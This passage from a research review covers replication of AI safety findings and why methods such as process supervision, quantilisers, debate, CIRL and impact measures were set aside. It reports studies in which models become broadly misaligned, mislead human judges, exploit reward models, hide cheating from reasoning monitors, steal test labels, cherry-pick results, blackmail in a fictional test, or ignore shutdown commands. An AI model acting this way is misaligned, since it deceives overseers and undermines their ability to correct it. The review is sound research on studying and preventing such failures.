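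Follow-up work came quickly. By the end of June, Tennant, Timm and colleagues (2025) had repeated and extended the study in *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, a one-week project on a training course. The same month, Chua and colleagues found that bad medical or security advice had a stronger effect than insecure code. In October, Afonin and colleagues got misaligned answers 2% to 17% of the time by putting examples of such advice in the prompt, without any training. Examples of insecure code had no effect in that setup.

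Other teams produced the effect with reinforcement learning, so it isn't confined to supervised fine-tuning. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) observes that most of this work identified a new cause of the effect and kept the original way of measuring it. Researchers collected examples much faster than they learned how often the effect occurs.

Schreiber and Goldstein's large replication appeared in May 2026, 15 months after the original. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on secure and insecure code, and wrote 240 new test prompts. GPT-4o became misaligned again, with the largest rise (23 points) on a test of deception. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a significant effect with both seeds tested. Three more showed it with one seed, and seven showed it with neither.

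The count of two out of 12 probably understates how common the effect is. Llama 3.1 70B counted as inconsistent because one of its two runs missed statistical significance, yet its average effect (1.5 points on a ten-point scale) was larger than Qwen3-235B's (1.1). With so few runs, an inconsistent result may only mean that the study was too small.

When Schreiber and Goldstein switched from code to reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned. The result supports the general claim but is less surprising, because their test prompts covered safety and harm, which are close to the topic of the training data.

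They argue that the problem is avoidable. In five of the seven affected runs on code, they found no significant misalignment when they stopped training early, and the model kept at least 90% of its new coding skill. This never worked with medical advice. Under hostile prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, so stopping early may sometimes hide the problem without removing it. Early stopping now needs independent replication too.

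Domingues and colleagues followed in November 2026 with a study of eight open models, using 13 training datasets and 3,202 test items that covered eight kinds of misbehaviour. They left out test items on the same subject as the training data. Models with nearly the same score on the original eight questions misbehaved in quite different ways. Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no misbehaviour, which is good evidence that the bad answers cause it. However, the study used only one seed for each combination of model and dataset. It also found no clear link between misbehaviour and model size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible (a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models).

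The claim that narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour has held up well. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a further test in which this happened to models with four different kinds of pretraining data. The idea that insecure code does this to models in general has not held up. Misalignment rates from different papers can't be compared directly, because they depend on each paper's questions, grader and cut-off for a bad answer.

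The replications are less independent than one might assume from their number. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the standard open model for studying the effect. Both large replications used LoRA adapters of the same rank as those in the original study. If the effect depends partly on the choice of model or adapter rank, papers that share those choices will keep getting similar results.

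Emergent misalignment held attention long enough for a serious replication, but it was one of the best-known safety results of 2025. Post-training methods change so quickly that people could easily lose interest in a less famous finding before anyone checks it.

### An unresolved case and a missing audit

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 paper, reported that RLHF can make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right. An ICLR Blogposts critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argues that bugs in the experiments threaten this conclusion. It also doubts that the set-up reveals much about standard RLHF. But it gives only partial evidence that fixing the problems removes the effect, and no complete replication seems to exist, so researchers who cite the finding don't have a good way to tell whether it is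 right.

Nobody appears to have measured what share of safety findings replicate. *Principles for meta science and AI safety replications*, a plan for a replication team, says there is no systematic effort to verify empirical safety papers. A small replication team ran a fellowship in summer 2026, but a handful of replications is too few to estimate a rate for the field.

Most other evidence is anecdotal. zroe1, a user of the forum LessWrong, complained of trouble replicating several well-received safety papers, including one they called "mostly false", but didn't name them. One researcher replied that many papers replicate only in part, and that whether this is a problem depends on what the papers claimed. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an attempt in a neighbouring field to replicate 18 published studies involving language models. None of the studies with working code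 reproduced in full.

Some commenters on the replication plan doubted that the field needs a special team, arguing that important findings attract scrutiny anyway and that companies test a safety technique before they adopt it. The planner replied that outsiders don't benefit from private tests, and that scrutiny often arrives after other researchers have built on a result. The case of emergent misalignment partly supports both sides. Researchers did repeat the work thoroughly, but only after a year of papers in which others largely relied on the original measurements without checking them.

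### Why repeats are rare

Many safety studies depend on models that outsiders can't use. Højmark and colleagues tested o3 for reward-seeking at stages of its training that aren't public, so vigji's different result for Olmo 3 could have come from the model, the training or a flaw in either study. If a company withdraws a model, nobody can repeat the original experiment exactly. A newer model may also have been pretrained on descriptions of a famous experiment and so recognise it as a test.

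Missing training details can seriously hinder replication. Schreiber and Goldstein lowered GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment while preserving 97.7% of the model's performance on the training task. A team trying to replicate the original result without knowing the learning rate could have missed most of the effect and wrongly blamed the first study.

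Researchers also get little credit for replications, and informal rewards can distort the work. One reader offered zroe1 $500 for a replication, half for a good-faith attempt and half only if the paper failed to replicate. *Principles for meta science and AI safety replications* warns against this kind of incentive, because a team with a mandate to find bad papers will find some. The plan also says that even a minimal replication could cost thousands of dollars in compute alone.

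### What a set of repeats would cost

Repeats on small models can be much cheaper than that. Li used about 235 GPU-hours for about 240 runs on models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, which is roughly one GPU-hour per run, at $3 an hour. Suppose a team tests five safety findings with four training methods, two model sizes and three seeds:

$$5 \times 4 \times 2 \times 3 = 120 \text{ runs} \approx 118 \text{ GPU-hours} \approx \$350.$$

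This estimate is optimistic because most of Li's runs trained on fixed data. At the smallest size, Li's version of GRPO used 46 times as much compute as SFT or DPO. If one of the four methods needs that much compute and the others take an hour per run, the total is 90 + 30 × 46 = 1,470 GPU-hours, or about $4,400. Labour may cost more than computing. By zroe1's estimate, a junior researcher needs 10 to 25 hours to check how solid a paper is, so five findings would take 50 to 125 hours.

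Replications on small models can also mislead. Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect from insecure code only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. A team that tested only models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters would probably have concluded that Betley and colleagues were wrong.

Memory alone makes replication much more expensive at frontier scale. At 16 bytes per parameter, fully training a 671-billion-parameter model takes about 10,700 GB of memory, or at least 135 H100 chips, compared with two for a 7-billion-parameter model. Schreiber and Goldstein used LoRA, which reduces this to roughly 1,340 GB, or 17 chips. But LoRA can't recreate a company's original training run, which would require far more steps, long generated answers and a large collection of training tasks that the company may never have published.

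### Shared tools, venues and archived models

Shared test frameworks make replications easier to run and compare. Li's framework covers 51 algorithms, and adding another requires only a new loss function. Domingues and colleagues let others add datasets and behaviours to their benchmark without changing its code. But everyone who uses a framework inherits its bugs, and Duede and Evans warn that early code and datasets can become a standard that crowds out equally promising alternatives. It makes sense to use shared frameworks for most replications and rebuild the most important studies from scratch, as the replication plan proposes.

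Researchers also need somewhere to publish replication results. The ICLR blog track has carried at least one detailed challenge to a safety paper. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes reproducibility checks built into peer review at another conference. Authors listed what their code should reproduce, an AI agent investigated, and human reviewers decided which concerns to raise. The process covered 133 tables and figures in 36 papers and raised 20 issues. It's a good way to catch broken code, but it doesn't test whether a finding holds for other models.

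*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls for treating every safety result as provisional until other teams have tried hard to break it, and for rewarding audits at least as highly as discoveries. That standard seems right for a result that a developer plans to rely on. But applying it to all of the more than 1,200 safety papers that major conferences accepted in 2025 would take effort better spent on the few that matter most.

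Archiving models would help with the access problem. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a public re-creation of a model from an earlier Anthropic study, along with its training data. The original had learned to exploit flaws in reward models while hiding this, and researchers had used it to test methods of finding hidden objectives. A re-creation may differ from the original in ways nobody notices, so it would be better to preserve the original where that is safe. Schreiber and Goldstein also ask companies that sell fine-tuning to give customers access to intermediate versions of their models.

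### AI agents that repeat studies

AI agents could make repeats much cheaper, but a failed attempt by an agent is weak evidence against a paper. In *RECLAIM*, the best agent reproduced 41% of papers that had released their code, data and model weights. Without released code, the best rate was 15%. Suppose a finding has an 80% chance of being sound, and an agent reproduces 41% of sound findings and no unsound ones. After the agent fails, the chance that the finding is sound is still

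$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.59}{0.8 \times 0.59 + 0.2} \approx 0.70.$$

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that its agent, Faraday, couldn't replicate several results that the researchers were confident were sound. The successes that agents report need checking too. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, although none passed verification.

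Anthropic has had better results by controlling how agents work. Its study on scalable oversight, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, appeared in April 2026, and a second project followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five Claude agents up to 48 hours to reduce one fault, such as deception or sycophancy, in a small open model. The agents had to describe each training method in writing before seeing its results, and a separate program scored the trained model on questions the agents couldn't see.

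For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents hadn't used. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults the researchers addressed.

That last comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had random measurement errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner would look about 5 points better than it was.

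Replication could use a set-up like Chen and colleagues', in which an agent writes the code and runs the experiments while a separate program scores the results on data the agent can't see. People should still check the agent's work instead of trusting its summary. Anthropic needed to check for cheating even with its controls in place. It had learned that Claude can steal test labels and cherry-pick results, so it used another copy of the model to review about 1,600 transcripts.

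Agents may also follow research fashions. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods that Anthropic's agents proposed used the same published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. If many laboratories use the same AI model to repeat one another's studies, they could all overlook the same problems, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between teams that work in different ways.

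## Which safety methods were dropped, and was there good reason?

Researchers have seldom dropped a safety method because an experiment showed that it didn't work. More often the method cost too much, needed stronger models than anyone had, or lost its audience to something newer. There are five main reasons for dropping a method:

- **Refuted:** a fair test showed that the method fails at its purpose.
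- **Superseded:** another method does the same job better or more cheaply.
- **Too costly at the time:** the method needed more labels, computing power or model ability than researchers had.
- **Never tested at scale:** the evidence stops at theory or toy problems.
- **Out of favour:** researchers moved on without any of the reasons above.

A method that was shown not to work can stay dropped, but one that was too expensive is worth reconsidering when prices fall or models improve. The table groups the main cases by why they were dropped.

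| Method | Main reason interest fell | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences in pretraining | Too costly at the time | Anthropic uses a version of it; results elsewhere are mixed |
| Process supervision | Too costly, and superseded where a program can check answers | Back in a changed form, for mathematical proofs |
| Quantilisers | Never tested at scale | Little used by name, but a common sampling method gives a similar guarantee |
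| Debate and iterated amplification | Models were too weak, and a theoretical problem was unsolved | Still a research topic |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Never tested at scale | One larger test, in Minecraft |
| Impact measures | Out of favour after technical objections | Little used for language models |

This sorting involves some judgement, because researchers rarely publish their reasons for leaving a topic. In one online discussion, a participant listed alignment ideas that the field had roughly abandoned, including quantilisers, impact measures and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Another asked whether the field had been right to abandon them, and the first replied that they were only describing what had happened. Others disputed several entries. The exchange is evidence of what some alignment researchers believe, but it doesn't show whether the methods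 work.

### Preferences in pretraining

Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to imitate offensive and careless text, and developers then use post-training to suppress that behavior. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried to teach models during pretraining which text not to imitate. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens and compared five alternatives to ordinary pretraining. The goals were to avoid toxic language, to avoid revealing personal information and to follow a Python style guide.

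The best alternative overall was conditional training. An automatic scorer rates each sentence or line of code $x^i$, and the developer puts a marker $c^i$ in front of it, "good" if the score reaches a threshold and "bad" if it doesn't. The model learns to predict the markers together with the text, by maximising

$$\log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^k, x^k).$$

When people use the model, the developer starts its output with the "good" marker. The model has still learned from the bad text, but it has also learned to distinguish it from good text.

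Conditional training cut the average toxicity score about thirteenfold, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It worked less well when started late. The final personal-information score was 0.0013 with markers throughout training, 0.0018 with markers in only the second half of the training tokens, and 0.0023 with markers in only the last tenth. Automated attackers needed ten rounds to get as much personal information from the model trained with markers throughout as they got from a fine-tuned model in one.

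But the models were tiny, and the experiment didn't include a strong version of RLHF. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, then left it out because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning in their tests. The "preferences" also came from automatic scorers, not from people.

Few groups followed up at first, most likely because of the cost. A developer who changes their mind about a preference can repeat fine-tuning in hours, but would have to restart pretraining from the beginning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes experiments on pretraining data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. The idea never quite disappeared, and in 2023 Google put similar markers on a fraction of the data for its PaLM 2 model.

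It returned in a broader form two years later. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters, trained them further on harmless mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training, and then measured how often harmful requests succeeded. With ordinary web data, the rate was 38.8%. Removing all but the safest text raised it to 43.8%, perhaps because the model had never seen anything it should refuse. Adding rewritten versions of the unsafe text lowered the rate to 33.6%, adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding lessons on why the content was harmful lowered it to 20.0%.

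Maini and colleagues also tagged harmful passages, much as Korbak's team had. About 8% of attacks succeeded when the tags were in the pretraining data, compared with about 30% when they appeared only in fine-tuning. This result, from a model 14 times as large, supports the original claim that timing matters.

*Alignment Pretraining* shifted the focus from toxic text to the behaviour of AI systems. It trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that included about 1% synthetic documents about well-behaved AI. On questions that had no matching documents, the rate of misaligned choices fell from 40% to 6%. After SFT and DPO, and with a prompt to behave well, the rate was still only 9% for models trained with the documents, against 34% for those trained without them. Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining gave most of the benefit, which matters because each full run took about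 20,000 H100 GPU-hours. However, the tests were simple choices between two actions, and the post-training did not include RLVR.

Korbak, by then at OpenAI, led a test of that missing step in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, the researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same documents. They then trained it with SFT and RLVR. On questions close to the training data, documents about good AI still gave better results than documents about bad AI. On realistic chat tests, the two kinds had similar effects, and on tests of the model as an agent, neither made a significant difference on average. OpenAI used no safety training in these runs, so the results don't show what happens when developers combine it with this kind of midtraining.

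Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that a little conflicting fine-tuning can undo the effect of alignment midtraining. They trained models of up to about 110 billion parameters on documents about a fictional shipping dispatcher who follows a charter of rules instead of chasing profit. They then fine-tuned the largest model on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often.

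The post-training method also mattered. In a different model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after SFT but by only 8 points after GRPO without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still chose profit. Baines and colleagues caution that they tested public versions of the method and that companies may use better ones.

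Anthropic reports more success in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Training on documents about the company's written principles for Claude and stories about admirable AI cut the rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%. In related runs, the improvement from such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic now uses them alongside fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to align Claude. The most likely explanation for the differing results is that pretraining helps when later training encourages the same behavior, and gives little protection when it doesn't.

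Waiting was therefore reasonable in 2023, though giving up on the method permanently would have been a mistake. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) traces the newer work back to the 2023 paper, and *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes a growing effort to move safety training earlier. But most of this work involves writing new text about how an AI should behave rather than scoring every sentence, so it only partly vindicates the original method.

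### Process supervision

Process supervision had stronger evidence behind it when interest fell. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. OpenAI used the labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. If three steps have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2, the solution scores 0.17, and the third step is the likely mistake. An outcome reward model is trained only on whether the final answer was right, so it has to infer where a solution went wrong.

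The researchers had a fixed model write many solutions to each problem and used a reward model to pick one. The step-level reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9% and the outcome model scored 63.8%. Those two models were trained on different data, but step-level scoring also did better in a smaller experiment with matched data.

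Lightman and colleagues also argued that process supervision is safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas outcome supervision rewards anything that reaches the right answer. Safety methods often make a model less capable, a loss known as an alignment tax. Process supervision performed better than outcome supervision, so they called its alignment tax negative.

OpenAI's experiment didn't test process reward models in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek tried this, and *DeepSeek-R1* lists it among the company's unsuccessful attempts, giving three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Labelling steps by hand is expensive, and labelling them automatically may not work well. A model under training will also learn to exploit the reward model, which the developer then has to retrain. DeepSeek still found these reward models good at choosing among finished answers,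 which is what OpenAI had tested, so the two results don't conflict. DeepSeek also warned readers not to conclude that the approach can't work, and it published no figures for the failed runs.

Later experiments support the third reason. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the step-level reward kept rising while success at the task peaked and then fell, much as happens when developers over-optimise an ordinary reward model. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes how models exploit such rewards. In one set-up, the algorithm compared each step with an average in a way that penalised solutions with many steps, so the model learned to write everything as a single step. In another, it wrote no reasoning steps. Adding a reward from a checking program helped, but when the researchers doubled the weight of the process reward, the run still collapsed after 365 training steps.

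Exploitation of process reward models may be easier to delay than to prevent. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that a reward model built without human step labels resisted exploitation substantially longer than one trained with them, though the model being trained eventually exploited both. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, still describes process rewards as more informative than outcome rewards but harder to collect and easier to exploit if badly specified, and notes that some systems combine the two.

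Some interest in judging a model's reasoning continued after R1. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey from May 2025, discusses step-level rewards as a way to give a model more useful feedback. In November 2025 DeepSeek itself returned to judging the reasoning, because a correct final answer can follow from faulty logic and a problem that asks for a proof often has no final answer to check. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), it trained a verifier to find faults in a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1, with experts' scores as the standard.

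A verifier rewarded only for accurate scores could justify a low score with faults that don't exist. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported faults were real, and included its ratings in the verifier's reward. The second model's average quality rating for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate.

The model that writes proofs also has to assess its own work. Provided it keeps to the required format, its reward is

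$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m,$$

where $R_Y = s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the model's own score and $m$ is the quality of its self-assessment. If a proof is worthless and the model calls it perfect, the reward is 0. If the model admits the failure and explains it accurately, the reward is 0.24. Only a complete proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

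Shao and colleagues trained a model using GRPO with these rewards. With a lot of test-time compute, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The verifier scores the whole proof rather than each step, so this isn't the method R1 rejected, but it does reward sound reasoning, which was the purpose of process supervision.

DeepSeek had good reason to prefer a checking program for problems with known answers. Judging a model's reasoning still has value where no such program exists, so its place on DeepSeek's list of failed attempts doesn't refute the method. The safety argument for it has weakened, though, because OpenAI and Google have since seen models learn to hide cheating when training penalized their reasoning. Rewarding reasoning that looks good could therefore make the reasoning less informative.

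### Limited optimisation

Some of the trouble with reward models comes from searching too hard for the highest score. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the quantiliser, a system that searches less hard. It starts with a distribution $\gamma$ of actions that people trust, such as those a competent human might take, ranks them by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q = 0.01$, it could draw 1,000 actions, keep the ten with the highest scores and choose one at random.

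The benefit is a guarantee about harms that nobody thought to measure. A quantiliser never makes an action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $\gamma$. For any cost $c$ that can't be negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

If one trusted action in a million is a disaster, a 1% quantiliser causes a disaster at most once in 10,000 choices, even if its value estimate ranks disasters highest. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action could choose a disaster every time.

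The KL penalty in RLHF also keeps a model near a trusted distribution, so some alignment researchers regard it as a more elegant quantiliser that the field adopted by accident, because outputs turned to nonsense without it. But its guarantee is much weaker than a quantiliser's. The KL divergence depends on the average logarithm of the change in probability, so a huge increase for one rare answer adds little to the penalty.

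A 1% quantiliser has a KL divergence of $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ from its trusted distribution. Suppose another system has the same KL budget, and its reward model badly overrates the one-in-a-million disaster. It can raise the chance of disaster to $p$ as long as

$$p \log\frac{p}{10^{-6}} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-10^{-6}} \;\le\; 4.6.$$

The largest $p$ that satisfies this is about 0.38. The chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared change in probability, comes out in between.

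| Limit on the system | Greatest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1% quantiliser | 0.01% |
| Same chi-squared divergence as the quantiliser | 1% |
| Same KL divergence as the quantiliser | 38% |

Whether this matters in practice depends on how badly a reward model can err. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if extreme errors are common enough. The reward models they measured didn't seem to have such errors, but they warned that future ones might. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found that penalties based on the chi-squared divergence prevented reward hacking better than KL penalties, and recommended using them instead.

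Recent recipes have weakened the KL penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* uses a formula that penalizes an answer by $1/k + \log k - 1$ when it has become $k$ times as likely as under the reference model, which gives 5.9 for a thousandfold increase and 12.8 for a millionfold one. R1-Zero multiplies this by a coefficient of 0.001, so the penalty for a millionfold increase is only about 0.013, while a typical advantage is around 1. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model at intervals, which loosens any limit further. If each stage allowed a hundredfold increase, three stages would allow a millionfold one. Some later recipes drop the penalty altogether.

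Dropping the penalty makes sense when a program supplies the reward. A correct answer is still correct if it looks nothing like the starting model's answers, and the penalty only slows the model's progress towards it. But if the program has loopholes, or the recipe ends with training on a learned reward model, the original reason for the penalty still applies. Nobody seems to have measured how dropping it affected safety across these recipes.

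Quantilisers have serious limitations. They need a trusted distribution that is already very safe, and they can't reliably find actions that are extremely rare in it. If only one in a billion answers from the trusted distribution solves a hard problem, a 1% quantiliser will almost never find it, and a quantiliser selective enough to find it could make disasters a billion times as likely. The safety guarantee also weakens over long tasks. If a system quantilises each of ten decisions separately at 1%, the combined limit on how many times likelier a disaster can become is $100^{10}$, which is too high to offer any protection.

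No experiment refuted quantilisation. It came out of agent foundations, now a tiny share of safety research, and few people were left to test it on language models. Yet a similar method, best-of-$n$ sampling, is widely used. It picks one of $n$ answers from the starting model, so it can't make any answer more than $n$ times as likely. Choosing the best of 100 therefore guarantees the same hundredfold limit as a 1% quantiliser, but the guarantee no longer holds once a developer trains the model on the chosen answers.

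### Debate and iterated amplification

Limited optimisation is designed for a judge who makes mistakes, while debate and iterated amplification are meant to make the judge better. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, who rewards the more convincing system. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors. The judge may be unable to follow a whole argument but can often check the one step in dispute. The paper proved that, in an idealised version, a judge with limited time could settle a far larger class of problems through debate than by reading a single proof.

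"AI safety via debate" tested a toy version of debate with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. Its accuracy was 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels, one honestly and one to mislead, and 59.4% without a debate.

Iterated amplification improves the judge in stages. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current model and combines the answers. The developer trains the model to give the combined answer directly, then repeats the process with the improved model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) used this method, with a simple program in place of the person, to teach a model five algorithmic tasks without showing it correct answers to the full problems.

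Two problems slowed this work. The models of the time were too small to argue well enough for useful experiments, and in 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a theoretical problem called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither side can find. Suppose a dishonest debater presents 100 equally plausible steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but has only a 1% chance of picking out the flawed step, so the dishonest argument looks stronger to the judge.

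Early trials with people were also discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) stated their result in the title, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*.

Debate worked better with stronger models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges were 88% accurate with a debate and 60% accurate without one. Weaker language models acting as judges reached 76% and 48%. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, as proponents of debate had hoped.

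These judges, however, lacked information that quotations from the story could supply. Safety researchers worry more about judges who have all the information but can't reason well enough to use it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic. Judges did better with debate than with a single AI adviser that argued for a randomly assigned answer. But compared with the weak judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the judge lacked information, and results on the other tasks were mixed.

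Research on obfuscated arguments has also progressed. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed rules under which an honest debater can win without needing much more computation than a dishonest one. Their proof assumes that small changes in the estimates for each step don't change the answer too much, and it is still unclear whether real arguments meet that condition.

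DeepSeek's proof checker uses a related idea. One model criticises a proof and another judges the criticism, which Shao and colleagues found easier than looking for faults from scratch. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. Like debate, it depends on the hope that checking a criticism is easier than producing one, although neither model argues for the proof.

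Debate was therefore ahead of its time in 2018, and the reason people had for setting it aside now only partly applies. Mixed results on reasoning tasks explain why published recipes still don't include it as a standard stage. In the online discussion, one alignment researcher said that market making, another scalable oversight proposal, was no more abandoned than debate or amplification, and that all techniques of this kind are hard to get working.

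### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and impact measures

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL; Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot starts out uncertain about its goal and has to learn it from what the person does, and the person has a reason to teach it. Ordinary RLHF instead fits one reward model and then optimises it as though it were certainly right.

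The same group showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) why uncertainty might make a robot accept being switched off. Let $U$ be the unknown value to the person of something the robot is about to do. The robot can act, switch itself off or wait for the person to decide. If the person allows the action only when $U$ is positive, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0),$$

so waiting is never worse than either alternative. Suppose $U$ is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 2 on average, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 6. If the person makes the wrong decision a fraction $e$ of the time, waiting is worth $6 - 10e$, which is still better than acting as long as $e$ is below 0.4.

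This incentive disappears once the robot is certain. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) gives examples in which a robot ignores a shutdown command because of a programming error in the rewards it considers possible. If the true reward isn't among them, the robot can become confident in a wrong one and treat the command as a human mistake.

A second objection is that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what people want. Someone who loses at chess might be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and succeeding. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that a preference for simple explanations can't separate a person's goals from their errors, so the designer has to add assumptions about how people go wrong.

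Stuart Russell, one of CIRL's inventors, replies that designers should give the machine a broad range of possible goals and never let it rule out the true one. A machine that is certain of the true goal wouldn't need switching off. That is fair, but the objection concerns machines that are certain of a wrong goal, and nobody knows how to guarantee that the range includes the true one. One participant in the discussion of abandoned ideas said CIRL was basically the right idea but hard to protect against this kind of error.

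CIRL was also hard to compute, because the robot has to plan while keeping track of every goal the person might have. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) made this workable in a version of Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible building goals. The assistant learned to predict people's actions and rewards, and it reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. This shows that CIRL's problems of scale can be overcome. The paper doesn't test the claim about shutdown, though, and nobody has shown that a frontier language model trained this way would be safer.

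Impact measures leave the goal alone and charge the machine for side effects. A robot told to carry a box across a room might knock over a vase if its reward doesn't mention vases. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in *Conservative Agency* (2019), subtracts a penalty for changing what the robot could achieve if it had other goals. In simplified form, the reward becomes

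$$R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the robot could do on goal $i$ after action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Suppose a short cut through the vase saves time worth 3 points but reduces the robot's prospects on a single other goal from 10 to 0. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the penalty is 5, so the robot goes round.

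A penalty on side effects needs a baseline to measure them against, and the baseline is hard to choose. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) found in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that simple penalties can give a machine a reason to stop people from making irreversible changes. If the baseline is a world in which the machine never acted, the machine may also undo its own good work. They fixed these faults in small test worlds by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Stuart Armstrong then pointed out that a machine might build a helper whose effects escape the penalty. A more basic objection is that people often want AI to have a large impact, such as curing a disease.

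*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) is a good reply to the charge that impact measures work only in toy worlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied their penalty in SafeLife, a much larger simulated world, using one randomly generated goal for comparison. The agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects. Nobody has an equally good reply to the objection about helpers.

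Impact measures are the clearest case here of a method that fell out of favour. The objections concern very capable machines that look for ways round a penalty, so they don't show that the method is useless for weaker ones. A coding agent that deletes files it wasn't asked to touch has a similar fault to the robot that breaks the vase. A penalty on lost options is worth testing in such agents, although "doing nothing" is harder to define for a language model than for a robot in a grid.

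### Why a count of revivals misleads

Science often rediscovers old papers. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, looked for delayed recognition in the citation histories of 22 million papers. Let $c_t$ be a paper's citations in year $t$ after publication, and let $t_m$ be the year in which they peak. The researchers drew a straight line from the first year to the peak and measured how far the paper fell below it:

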